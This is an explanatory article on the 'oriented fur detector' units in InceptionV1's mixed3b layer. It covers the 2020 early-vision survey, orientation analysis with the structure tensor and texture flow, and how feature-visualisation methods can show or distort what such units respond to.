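# Fur-parting and oriented texture detectors in convolutional vision networks

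## Image classifiers and the discovery of units that respond to fur

Oriented fur detectors are units in a neural network that respond to places where fur parts, as hair parts on a human head. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described them in 2020 in a survey of the early layers of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The units formed as the network trained on labelled photographs, without anyone designing them, and the researchers found them while examining the early layers one unit at a time. Trying to explain a trained network through its individual parts and the connections between them is called mechanistic interpretability.

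### Units, weights and receptive fields

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A convolutional layer computes new numbers from small patches of that grid by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. For example, for a grey-scale patch of three by three pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, the weights might be −1 for each pixel in the left column, 0 for the middle column and +1 for the right. A patch with a black left column and a white right column then gives 3. An evenly grey patch gives 0, because the outer columns cancel, and a patch with white on the left and black on the right gives −3. The layer then applies a rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the three patches end up at 3, 0 and 0. The nine weights therefore detect vertical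 edges with the dark side on the left.

The layer repeats this calculation with the same nine weights at every position, producing a map of where such edges lie. Each map is a channel of the layer, and researchers call the function that computes it a unit or a neuron. (Real units also add a constant to the sum before the ReLU.) Because the weights are the same everywhere, a unit that responds to a fur parting in the top left corner of a picture will respond to the same parting in the bottom right.

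The next layer does the same with the channels of the layer below instead of the colours. Each of its units has a separate small grid of weights for every unit underneath. At each position in the grid, activity in the earlier unit excites the later unit (raises its response) if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A second-layer unit with positive weights for vertical edges at three vertically stacked positions would respond best to a longer vertical edge. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the research programme behind the survey, bases its whole approach on this arithmetic: if one knows what the units in two neighbouring layers respond to, one can read the weights between them as a procedure.

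A unit's receptive field is the patch of the original image that can affect it at one position, and it grows with depth. A three-by-three unit on top of a three-by-three layer covers five by five pixels, and downsampling layers between convolutions make the field grow much faster.

Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the network's errors on labelled photographs. Training scores only the category that the network assigns to each photograph. Nick Cammarata and colleagues, who studied a different group of units in *Curve Detectors* (2020), remark that training does not explicitly reward the network for forming units that are meaningful to people, and that it is surprising to find any.

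### InceptionV1 and its diet of dogs

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection whose annual recognition contest used 1,000 categories, about a hundred of them kinds of dog. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, the paper that introduced InceptionV1, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) show a Siberian husky beside an Eskimo dog to illustrate how fine the distinctions between categories can be, and they note that labelling such pictures may take expert raters. Breeds of similar build can differ in their coats, so sensitivity to fur plausibly helps a network trained on these photographs tell them apart.

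Szegedy and his co-authors entered the network in the 2014 contest as GoogLeNet, and it set a new state of the art for classifying images and locating objects in them. It has 22 layers with weights. Much stronger classifiers replaced it in practice long ago, but it remains a standard subject of interpretability research because its internals are so well documented. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) traces a path through its middle layers to features that include one for dogs with fluffy white fur.

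The first three layers are ordinary convolutions, which researchers label conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. The Inception modules follow, starting with mixed3a and mixed3b. Each module runs four branches in parallel on the same input, then stacks their outputs. Three of the branches use one-by-one, three-by-three and five-by-five filters respectively, and the fourth takes local maxima first. In mixed3b the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 units, for a total of 480.

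A direct connection from the 256 units of mixed3a to the 96 units of the five-by-five branch would need 614,400 weights. The network's designers reduced this to 84,992 by inserting 32 intermediate channels, each a weighted mixture of the mixed3a units at a single position. Tracing a fur detector to its inputs through this branch therefore involves two sets of weights. Olah and his colleagues usually multiply them together and treat the product as if it joined the layers directly, though they acknowledge that this skips a ReLU in between.

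The unit counts and grid sizes in the table below come from Szegedy and colleagues. The receptive fields follow from the filter sizes and strides in the same paper, and the last column draws on the 2020 survey.

| Layer | Units | Grid of positions | Largest receptive field, in pixels | Some of what the units respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 × 7 | edges at a given angle, contrasts of colour |
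| conv2d1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 11 × 11 | edges, whichever side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 56 × 56 | 19 × 19 | lines, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | 28 × 28 | 59 × 59 | curves, small circles, fur-like patches |
| mixed3b | 480 | 28 × 28 | 91 × 91 | object boundaries, larger curves, eyes, fur partings |

The input image is 224 by 224 pixels, so even the widest unit in mixed3b covers only about two fifths of the image's width. In a close portrait of a dog, that is enough to cover a patch of coat or part of the face.

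### The survey of early vision

The five layers hold 1,056 units. Olah's group treated them as the network's "early vision", a term from neuroscience, and set out to sort all of them. The survey appeared in a series on circuits, which are sets of units and the weights that join them. Distill, the online journal that ran the series, explained that the network was chosen because its roughly 10,000 units, though many, were few enough for a group of people to work through. It also asked readers to treat the contents as "early stage exploratory research".

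The survey sorted units into families, which are sets of units in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. A dozen units might respond to one pattern at a dozen angles, or in different colours. Families account for the first of the early layers almost completely and the later ones less neatly. According to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs* (2020), from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, two categories cover 85% of conv2d0, while mixed3b needs more than a dozen. The survey compared this sorting to the story of Mendeleev shuffling cards for the chemical elements, in which he found a useful arrangement before there was any theory of why it worked.

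To decide what a unit responds to, the researchers looked at feature visualisations, which are images optimised to activate the unit strongly, and at dataset examples, which are real photographs that activate it. They also examined the weights connecting the unit to the layers below and above. They preferred their own judgement to Network Dissection, an automatic method that names a unit after the labelled concept whose presence best matches its activity, because that method gave some odd results in mixed3b. For example, it matched unit 372 most closely with cats, but on inspection the unit seemed to respond to whiskers on the left.

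The survey acknowledged the weaknesses of human judgement. The researchers suspected that some families were real groupings in the network, but they described many others as categories of convenience, or as groupings in which they had little confidence. A few units became the subject of whole articles, while many got only a few minutes of inspection. In a conference talk from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units "quite well", with roughly 80% coverage in early vision.

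*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later examined the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a larger learned set. It decomposed unit 44 in conv2d1, which the survey had left uncategorised, into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and edge-like patterns. The unit was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several unrelated things, so no single label would have fitted it. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) used an algorithm to compare features of mixed3b after rotating and reflecting the images, and the resulting clusters largely agreed with the families that people had drawn up by eye. This makes it less likely that the taxonomy as a whole is an artefact of human taste, though it does not confirm each family in it.

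### What the survey reported about fur

In 2017, *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, listed cat fur among the things that activate units in mixed4e. The 2020 survey found fur units five modules earlier in the network and claimed that they respond to how the fur lies.

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" briefly describes "oriented fur detectors" in mixed3b, which detect fur parting, as hair does on a person's head. The network builds them from fur precursors, units in mixed3a that respond to small patches of fur-like texture, by combining these so that they converge in a particular way. The paper calls the circuit interesting and says it is probably quite specific to ImageNet's emphasis on dogs. It is one of a handful of circuits in the layer that the paper illustrates with a diagram.

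The remark about dogs is a reasonable conjecture. The survey's general view was that gradient descent creates an early feature only if later features can use it, and fur detectors are very useful to a network that has to tell a hundred breeds apart. But the survey did not compare InceptionV1 with a network trained without dog images to see whether the fur units would disappear.

Two further articles in the series mention the units. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) include them in a figure whose caption describes them as detecting "fur parting in a particular way". They list the fur units among several large families whose members are rotated versions of one another, but do not say how many units this family contains. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that the five-by-five branch of mixed3b holds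 a disproportionate number of fur detectors, along with boundary and eye detectors. They do not quantify this for fur, but they found all 30 of the layer's curve-related units in that branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 units, and they estimate the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in 10^20.

Fur detectors have been studied much less than some other families of units. Two articles cover the ten curve detectors of mixed3b, one on their behaviour and one on the circuit that produces them, and *Zoom In* lists seven separate lines of evidence that they detect curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* covers a family of fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. None of the nine articles in the series is about fur. Anyone who cites the fur detectors as an established finding is therefore relying on a few short passages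 and the figures beside them. The researchers who wrote those passages had by then examined thousands of units and knew the network well, so their judgement deserves some weight, but readers have much less evidence to check it against than they do for curves.

The claim does not fit a common way of talking about texture. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), a study of another classifier, VGG-19, uses "texture detector" for units that respond to a pattern regardless of its position and angle. Its example is a unit that responds to a dark grid on a brighter background however the grid is shifted or turned. It uses "shape detector" for units that are sensitive to where a pattern lies. An oriented fur detector fits neither category well. Fur is a texture, but if Olah's group interpreted these units correctly, the same coat would activate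 one of them strongly where the hairs part in the right way and much less where they all lie flat.

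## How a texture can have an orientation

A texture is a pattern whose statistics stay the same when the viewing window shifts. For example, moving a picture frame a metre along a gravel path brings different stones into view, but their typical size and spacing hardly change. A dog's eye is not a texture in this sense, because a small shift of the frame takes it out of view. Real surfaces meet this definition only approximately and over a limited area.

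The definition requires a texture to look the same when the frame shifts, but not when it rotates. Gravel also looks the same when the frame rotates, and researchers call such textures isotropic. Combed fur, grass and brushed metal look different, because their strokes then run through the frame at another angle. These textures are oriented, or anisotropic. A unit can therefore detect a texture and still be sensitive to angle. The VGG-19 study uses "texture detector" more narrowly than usual, excluding such units.

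Comparing pairs of pixels makes the distinction between isotropic and oriented textures exact. Let C(d) be the product of the brightnesses at two points separated by a fixed displacement d, averaged over many starting points, with brightness measured relative to the picture's average. In a texture, C(d) is the same in every part of the pattern. In an isotropic texture, it also depends only on the length of d. In fur whose strokes lie at 60 degrees, C(d) stays high as d lengthens along the strokes, because both points often fall on the same hair, but drops quickly as d lengthens across them. C(d) always equals C(−d), because the two points form the same pair whichever one starts from, so statistics of this kind can be used to find the angle of a hair but not which end is the root.

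*From Contour to Texture* proposes that human vision judges the shape of a surface from its texture in two ways. It relies on how much the pattern looks compressed from place to place when the texture is isotropic, and on how the strokes curve when the texture is strongly oriented, assuming that the strokes follow the straightest available paths along the surface.

### Why averaging brightness gradients fails

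Angles in this report are measured anticlockwise from the horizontal, so a stroke at 60 degrees leans like a forward slash and one at 120 degrees leans like a backslash.

The obvious way to find the angle of a stroke is to use the brightness gradient. At each pixel, the gradient is an arrow that points in the direction where the image gets lighter fastest, and its length is the steepness of the change. Its horizontal part is the brightness of the pixel on the right minus that of the pixel on the left, divided by two. The vertical part is calculated the same way from the pixels above and below. The gradient points at right angles to an edge.

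On both sides of a light hair on a darker coat, the brightness gradient points towards the hair. If the hair lies at 60 degrees, the gradient points at 150 degrees on its lower right side and at 330 degrees on its upper left side. These opposite gradients average to zero. Every hair in the patch contributes such a pair, so the average gradient of a well-combed coat contains almost no information about how the hair lies.

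*Processing of Oriented Patterns* (Witkin and Kass, 1988), a patent mainly about pictures of underground rock layers, describes this cancellation and notes that blurring the image first does not help, because it gives the same result as blurring the gradients afterward. The remedy is to double the angle of every gradient before averaging. The arrow at 150 degrees moves to 300, and the arrow at 330 moves to 660, which is the same direction as 300, so the two sides of the hair reinforce each other. Halving the angle of the average gives back 150 degrees, and adding a quarter turn gives 240, which is the same orientation as 60.

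Witkin and Kass also filter the image before computing gradients. They remove very gradual changes in brightness, which come more from lighting than from the surface, and the finest detail, which is mostly noise.

### The structure tensor

The same calculation has a matrix form called the structure tensor. Josef Bigun and Gösta Granlund introduced it in 1987, and two other groups, one of them Kass and Witkin, arrived at it independently at about the same time, according to Bigun and Alonso-Fernandez (2025), in *Note on the Construction of Structure Tensor*. Write gx and gy for the horizontal and vertical parts of the gradient at a pixel. The tensor for a window of the image is

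```
J = | Jxx  Jxy |
    | Jxy  Jyy |
```

where Jxx is the average of gx² over the window, Jyy the average of gy², and Jxy the average of gx times gy. The average usually gives more weight to pixels near the centre. Reversing a gradient changes the sign of both gx and gy, which leaves all three products as they were. Opposite gradients therefore add up instead of cancelling.

A matrix of this kind has two perpendicular axes, its eigenvectors, and a number for each, its eigenvalue. Here an eigenvalue is the average squared gradient along its axis. Call the larger one λ1 and the smaller one λ2. The axis that belongs to λ1 lies across the strokes, at the angle

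φ = ½ atan2(2Jxy, Jxx − Jyy)

where atan2(b, a) is the angle of an arrow that goes a units to the right and b units up. The factor of one half undoes the doubling. The strokes themselves lie at φ + 90 degrees. The coherence of the window is

(λ1 − λ2) / (λ1 + λ2) = √((Jxx − Jyy)² + 4Jxy²) / (Jxx + Jyy)

Neither eigenvalue can be negative, so coherence runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 when all the gradients lie along a single axis, and 0 when no axis stands out, as in gravel. A window of constant brightness has no gradients, so its coherence is undefined.

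Witkin and Kass tried the method on a picture of wood grain with a knot in it. At each point they drew a short needle whose angle showed the local orientation and whose length showed the coherence. The pattern was strongly oriented everywhere except near the knot. *Computing Oriented Texture Fields*, which also works from gradients, treats the angles and coherences as two new images that any later analysis of an oriented texture requires.

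Neither image identifies the material. Witkin and Kass point out that bands, irregular streaks and pairs of dots can all share the same map of angles. An earlier paper, *Analyzing Oriented Patterns* (Kass and Witkin, 1985), proposed splitting an image into a flow field, which gives the angle of the pattern at each point, and a residual pattern, which is what remains once the flow is straightened. In a streak of paint, the flow field is the path of the brush, and the residual pattern reflects how the paint sat on the bristles. By analogy, the flow field in a dog's coat is the direction of the hair, and the residual pattern holds its colour and thickness. If the units in mixed3b are fur detectors, they must depend on both to some extent.

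Images with the same orientation and coherence can look very different. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz, 2018) tested another image classifier with 225 synthetic textures, 15 from each of 15 photographs. The 15 textures from one photograph shared its statistics but differed in detail. Each texture also had a noise counterpart. Any image can be built from waves of different widths and angles, and the noise images kept the strength of every wave but scrambled how the waves lined up. Bigun and Alonso-Fernandez show that the structure tensor depends only on those strengths, which make up the image's power spectrum. A picture of fur and its noise counterpart therefore have the same orientation and coherence over the whole image, although the noise has no distinct hairs.

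### A parting seen through one window

If all the strokes in a patch of fur lie at 60 degrees and every gradient has length 1, the gradients point at 150 or 330 degrees, so gx is −0.866 or 0.866 and gy is 0.5 or −0.5. This gives Jxx = 0.75, Jyy = 0.25 and Jxy = −0.433, which is negative because gx and gy always have opposite signs. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the coherence is 1. The angle formula gives ½ atan2(−0.866, 0.5), which is −30 degrees, and adding 90 degrees gives the stroke angle of 60 degrees.

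Now suppose a vertical parting runs down the middle of the window, with strokes still at 60 degrees on the right but at 120 degrees on the left, so that the two sides form a V. Taken separately, the left half has the same Jxx and Jyy as the right half, but its Jxy is +0.433. Its coherence is also 1, and its orientation is correctly computed as 120 degrees.

Averaging over the whole window cancels the two values of Jxy and leaves Jxx = 0.75 and Jyy = 0.25. The gradients now appear horizontal and the strokes vertical, at 90 degrees, with a coherence of 0.5. This estimate is wrong by 30 degrees on both sides of the parting.

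The low coherence is a sign that one angle does not describe the window well, but it does not identify a parting. Several quite different patches produce exactly the same matrix:

- crosshatching, with strokes at 60 and 120 degrees crossing each other everywhere
- a smooth fan of strokes, spread evenly over angles from about 36 to 144 degrees
- upright hairs over an isotropic background that contributes half of the total squared gradient

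Bigun and Alonso-Fernandez write that when a window contains several orientations, the tensor shows that no single orientation fits, but not which ones are present. They recommend filters that each respond to a narrower range of angles. Such filters could recover 60 and 120 degrees from the parting, but summing their responses over the whole window would give the same two angles for the crosshatching.

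Smaller windows help because a sequence of readings shows the parting, even though no single reading does. As a narrow window slides from left to right across the parting, the orientation starts at 120 degrees, passes through 90 at the line and settles at 60. The coherence falls from 1 to 0.5 and rises again. However, a small window contains few hairs, so noise affects each estimate more. Witkin and Kass used Gaussian windows with width parameters from about 2 to 64 pixels.

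### Orientation, direction and the orientation field

A stroke's orientation repeats after half a turn. A hair also has a direction, from root to tip, which repeats only after a full turn. A hair that grows up and to the right, at 60 degrees, leaves the same stroke in a picture as one that grows down and to the left, at 240 degrees. In a close photograph, the hairs' taper or overlap may show which way they grow, but the structure tensor does not encode this direction.

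An orientation field gives the orientation of the strokes at every point of an image. The field changes slowly along the flank of a short-haired dog, as the coat follows the body, and abruptly across the line of a parting. In a whorl, hairs spiral around a point or spread from it like spokes. The field has no value at that point, which mathematicians call a singular point, because strokes of every orientation meet there.

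A stroke looks the same after half a turn, so an orientation field can have singular points that a field of arrows cannot. Fingerprints have such points where three sets of ridges meet in a triangle. The ridges turn through only 180 degrees along a small circle around such a point. Their orientation matches where the circle closes, but an arrow that turned with them would end up pointing backwards.

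Finding a whorl does not require knowing which way the hairs point. Shu and Jain, in *Vector Field Analysis for Oriented Patterns*, build on an earlier result that orientation alone is enough to characterise a flow pattern and locate its critical point. They fit a model in which the flow changes linearly with position, then classify the result by how much it rotates, spreads or deforms. However, orientation alone cannot distinguish a whorl that spreads outwards from one that runs inwards, because reversing every hair produces the same strokes.

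The parting in the worked example has a direction as a whole, even though each of its strokes has only an orientation. The V opens upwards. Turning the picture by 180 degrees keeps every stroke's angle the same but puts the strokes at 120 degrees on the right and those at 60 degrees on the left, which makes an upside-down V. Both patterns have the same structure tensor over the whole window. They also have the same power spectrum, because a 180-degree turn never changes it, so no measurement based on that spectrum alone can tell them apart. A detector that distinguishes the two partings must register which orientation lies on which side, as a convolutional unit can do with different weights in the left and right halves of its grid.

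A parting's visibility in the orientation field depends on the angle between the hair and the parting line. The review *Canonical circuit computations for computer vision* describes texture boundaries as places of local contrast, such as a difference in orientation. It cites behavioural experiments in which this contrast mattered more than the similarity of the elements within a region.

*Canonical circuit computations for computer vision* holds that contrast marks the boundary. If so, some partings should be much easier to detect than others. The table shows the results of the formulas above for a vertical parting with hair that leaves the line at various angles.

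| Angle between hair and parting line | Strokes on the left | Strokes on the right | Difference in orientation | Average over the whole window | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 90° | 0° | vertical | 1 |
| 30° | 120° | 60° | 60° | vertical | 0.5 |
| 45° | 135° | 45° | 90° | none | 0 |
| 60° | 150° | 30° | 60° | horizontal | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0° | 0° | 0° | horizontal | 1 |

The contrast is greatest at 45 degrees and disappears at both ends of the table. Hair at right angles to the parting line grows in opposite directions on the two sides, at 180 degrees on the left and 0 on the right, but all its strokes are horizontal. Its orientation field is therefore the same as that of fur combed straight across with no parting. A unit that relied on stroke orientation alone would miss the parting, though a photograph may still show it through a strip of bare skin or a change in shading.

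### Texture flow

Zucker (1986), in *The computational connection in vision*, gave fur patterns and wheat fields as examples of "surface coverings", in which many contours together cover a surface, and called orientation their local ingredient. The standard way to find orientation at the time was to try a line template at every angle and position and keep the strongest matches. Zucker ran this method with eight angles on a picture of two curves close together and kept the top 45% of responses. The output was a thick smear that filled the space between the curves, and the original curves could not be recovered from it. The method worked for straight, high-contrast lines that were far apart, but it failed for curved lines close together and for oriented textures. Fur is usually an oriented texture made of curved lines close together.

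Zucker solved this by using neighbouring estimates to correct one another. Each point starts with a rough orientation, the points around it provide an estimate of how the lines curve, and repeated adjustment brings the two into agreement. *Toward Discrete Geometric Models for Early Vision* (Iverson, 1994) extended this method from single curves to texture flow, which is a dense pattern of locally parallel strokes. Hair is a standard example, and the thesis includes test images of fur, tree bark and fingerprints.

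Iverson's program used eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, to cover the 180 degrees after which a stroke's orientation repeats. It allowed a point to have more than one orientation, because a map with one value per pixel misrepresents corners and overlapping patterns. The program can therefore distinguish two of the patches that a single structure tensor confuses. In crosshatching, two flow fields cover the same area. In a pattern of parallel lines that abruptly change angle, the program found two fields that met along a common border, accurate to within two pixels. Iverson interpreted such a border as a sign of either a break in the flow or one surface hiding another. A parting in fur should produce this kind of border, as should the outline of one furry animal in front of another whose coat lies at a different angle.

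Describing whorls and fans requires curvature as well as orientation. *On the perceptual organization of texture and shading flows*, by Ohad Ben-Shahar and Zucker, argues that a local description of texture flow must include two curvatures. The tangential curvature is the rate at which orientation changes along a stroke, and the normal curvature is the rate at which it changes sideways from one stroke to the next. Both are zero in straight, parallel fur. Where strokes spread like spokes from a centre, the tangential curvature is zero because each spoke is straight, and the normal curvature at distance r from the centre is 1/r. Where strokes form concentric rings, the tangential curvature is 1/r and the normal curvature is zero. At a sharp parting, the normal curvature is extremely large because the orientation jumps within a single sideways step.

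Iverson tested the program on a pattern of dots that both rotated and spread around a centre. A version that assumed the second curvature, normal curvature, was zero left gaps near the centre. The gaps closed when Iverson allowed three values for this curvature.

Studies of human vision suggest that a rapid change of orientation is not enough to define a parting. *Curvature and the perceptual organization of texture flows* (2002) notes that earlier experiments had mostly used straight, exactly parallel strokes, for which a change of orientation does look like the edge of a region. Curved flows could still look like one coherent surface despite changes of orientation and even singular points, just as a coat with a whorl in it still looks like one coat.

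In Ben-Shahar's *Visual saliency and texture segregation without feature gradient* (2006), observers consistently saw sharp features in textures whose orientation varied smoothly everywhere. The rate of change of orientation did not predict where these features appeared, but the two curvatures together did. People can therefore see a line in a coat where the orientation field has no break.

The survey describes the InceptionV1 units as detecting fur-like patches that converge in a particular way, which fits a smooth fan of hair as well as a sharp V. Distinguishing these possibilities would require test images of both that span the same range of angles but differ in how wide the transition is between the two sides.

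## How feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image to increase a chosen unit's response, while the network's weights stay fixed. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published an influential version for InceptionV1 in 2017. When Olah's group later sorted the units in the early layers, they used these pictures as labels for them, much as programmers use variable names, without claiming that a picture captures everything a unit does.

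### The algorithm

Write x for the image and a(x) for the unit's activation. The optimisation looks for the image that maximises

```
a(x) − λR(x)
```

where R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets its strength. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses this form. With no penalty, the update at each step, as given in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), is

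```
x ← x + η ∂a/∂x
```

The gradient ∂a/∂x gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the activation rises as that pixel gets brighter. The step size is η.

The vertical-edge unit has weights of −1, 0 and +1 in its three columns. While it is active, its gradient equals these weights, so every step lightens the right column and darkens the left. With η = 0.1, mid-grey pixels reach white and black in about five steps, and the activation reaches its maximum of 3. Starting from an even grey would fail because the weighted sum would be zero, and a ReLU at zero gives no gradient. Starting from noise avoids this by making the unit active at some positions.

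For a unit several layers up, the gradient depends on the current image, and the unit's activation has many local maxima. Gradient ascent therefore finds one image that activates the unit strongly, but other images may activate it more.

Without further measures, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the unit but resembles no photograph. *Feature Visualization* relates this noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. The noise seems to come partly from downsampling inside the network, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

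The 2017 method suppresses the noise in two ways. First, it stores the image as a sum of waves, a Fourier parameterisation, and scales them so that broad and fine waves carry equal energy. Photographs have much more energy in broad waves, so a step in this form changes broad patterns more than fine ones. It also separates the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs. Second, the method shifts, resizes and rotates the image slightly at random before each step. A patch of fur still activates a fur unit after a small shift, but patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment no longer do.

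With the settings that Olah and his co-authors used for most of their pictures, the procedure is:

1. Start with random noise, stored as waves.
2. Pad the image by 16 pixels and shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Resize it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, and rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
4. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.
5. Run the network, compute the gradient, and change the waves using Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.05.
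6. Repeat from step 2 with new random choices, and stop after 2,560 steps.

The stopping point for the optimisation is chosen for convenience. The activation was still rising slowly when the team ran the optimisation for much longer. They could not tell whether representing the image in Fourier form only speeds up the search or also leads to different images.

### Stroke angles and fine hairs

The rotations must be small if the picture is to show an orientation. Suppose a unit's response to strokes at angle θ is 1 + cos 2(θ − 60°), which is 2 at 60 degrees and 0 at 150. If the program rotates the image by a random angle between −Δ and Δ, the average response becomes

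```
1 + k cos 2(θ − 60°),   k = sin(2Δ) / (2Δ)
```

with Δ in radians in the denominator. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, k is above 0.99, so almost nothing is lost. For 45 degrees it is 0.64, and for 90 degrees it is zero. Strokes at every angle then score the same, and the finished picture would give no clue to the unit's orientation.

Even with small rotations, the exact angles in the visualisation are unreliable. In this example, strokes 5 degrees off the best angle reduce the average response by less than 1%, so the optimisation has little signal for correcting them.

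Penalties on fine detail are a bigger problem for fur. *SALVE* (2025) includes a penalty on total variation, which in its simplest form is the sum of the absolute differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, a row of pixels that crosses ten white hairs on a black coat has a total variation of 20, because the brightness changes by 1 at both edges of each hair. A single white band as wide as the ten hairs combined has a total variation of only 2. The penalty therefore favours a few broad strokes over many fine ones, whatever the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* warns that such penalties suppress real edges along with noise.

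The 2017 settings do not include this penalty, but they slow the growth of fine waves and stop before the image has settled. So the rough angle of the strokes in a fur picture seems more reliable than their width or number.

A later technique, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), constrains the waves more tightly by keeping the strength of each one at its value in a typical image and changing only how they line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* still used MACO in December 2025. Fixing the wave strengths should also fix the image's structure tensor, and with it the overall orientation and coherence, before the optimisation begins. If the typical image has no strong overall orientation, the result cannot show fur lying at 60 degrees throughout, because strokes at that angle in one part would have to be offset by strokes at other angles elsewhere.

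### One position or the whole channel

The optimisation can maximise a unit's response at a single position, or the total over the whole channel. Olah and his co-authors used the whole channel for most of their pictures. Each position in the early layers covers only a small part of the image, so the pictures for mixed3a show a tiling of small patterns, as the appendix to *Feature Visualization* explains.

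Tiling does no harm if the unit responds to a uniform texture, but it can hide how the parts of a pattern are arranged. Santiago Cadena and colleagues described such a unit from VGG-19 in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018). Optimising an image for one position showed that the unit responded to a circular pattern at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left. They then optimised a larger image so that every crop would activate the unit, which is close to maximising a whole channel. The result looked like a field of oriented edges, without the circular pattern.

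The same problem should affect partings. Neighbouring positions in mixed3b are 8 pixels apart, and each can cover up to 91 pixels, so the same strokes have to activate the unit at many positions at once. If a unit responds to a V-shaped parting, the image may contain rows of Vs placed side by side. These form a zigzag, because the right half of one V and the left half of the next make an upside-down V. Optimising for a unit that responds to upside-down Vs could produce the same zigzag, shifted sideways. The image would show that the unit depends on two orientations, but not which parting it detects. The optimisation might avoid this by leaving gaps between the Vs, but an image made for a single position is a safer guide.

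### Finding the range of images that activate a unit

Cadena and his colleagues were mainly interested in a different weakness. A single image shows one thing that activates a unit, but not how much the image could change without losing the activation. They started from the distinction in neuroscience between simple and complex cells in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes at a certain angle only if the light and dark bars fall in the right places, while a complex cell responds wherever the bars fall. In a realistic model, the complex cell's response stays above 80% of its maximum for every placement, but one placement still produces a slightly stronger response than the others. Ordinary optimisation finds that placement, so it produces the same kind of picture for both cells.

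Cadena and colleagues therefore optimised a batch of images together, each the size of the unit's receptive field, to maximise

```
Σ a(xi) + α Σ log P(xi) + λ min d(xi, xj)
```

The first term is the total activation. P(x) is the probability of an image under PixelCNN++, a statistical model of natural images, and α was 0.0005. The last term is a diversity objective. It uses the distance d(xi, xj) between the two most similar images, measured between the activations they cause in the layer below. The average distance would work badly because it can be high even when the images show only two patterns. For the complex cell, half the images could show the stripes in one position and half in the opposite one.

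A larger λ makes the images more varied but eventually lowers the activation. The team tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest at which the batch averaged at least 90% of the maximum activation. They chose the 90% threshold by eye, judging where the images began to deteriorate.

For each of the 256 units in one middle layer of VGG-19, the smallest distance between images could grow at least twofold, and for some units a hundredfold, while activation fell by no more than 10%. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so the tolerance came from training and not from the architecture alone.

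The team then tested which kinds of change each unit tolerated. In the shift test, they optimised an image twice the width of the receptive field to maximise the unit's average activation across crops of the image. They divided this average by the activation from the batch of varied images. The ratio was high for texture detectors and much lower for shape detectors, such as a unit that responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field.

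Another test averaged pairs of varied images, pixel by pixel. Shape detectors still responded strongly to these blends, because they tolerate small local changes to a fixed layout, but texture detectors did not. Shift tolerance tended to be lower where scores on this test were higher, and it was lower in deeper layers.

ResNet-50, a network with connections that skip layers, gave quite different results, though it had learned the same classification task with comparable accuracy. Its early units allowed less variation, and almost none passed the shift test. Conclusions about VGG-19 therefore cannot be applied to InceptionV1, which Cadena's team did not examine.

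The same tests would be useful for fur. A unit that responds to straight, combed fur should pass the shift test, because crops of a combed coat all look much the same. A parting detector should fail it, because most crops would misplace or reverse the parting. A varied batch at the 90% threshold could show whether smooth fans of hair activate the parting detector as well as sharp Vs do.

*Feature Visualization* applies a different diversity term to unit 143 in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b. Without the term, the unit's picture has eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. With it, some pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves. The paper concludes that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly support this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

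That term compares images by their Gram matrices. An entry in the matrix multiplies the responses of two channels at each position and sums the products over the whole image:

```
Gij = Σ ai(position) · aj(position)
```

Summing over positions discards the layout, so a V and an upside-down V would have similar Gram matrices in a layer that registers only local strokes. The diversity term works well for showing that a fur unit does not need eyes, but it would do little to make the optimisation produce both kinds of parting. The 2017 article also warns that rewarding differences between images can add unrelated details, including eyes.

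### What an optimised image establishes

Anyone with the network can feed an optimised image into it and confirm that the image activates the unit. Photographs are harder to interpret because the features that activate a unit appear alongside others that do not. A unit that is active on pictures of dogs might respond to the coat, the outline of the body or the grass behind it. Optimisation starts from random noise, so any structure that appears is there because it raised the activation or because the regulariser favoured it.

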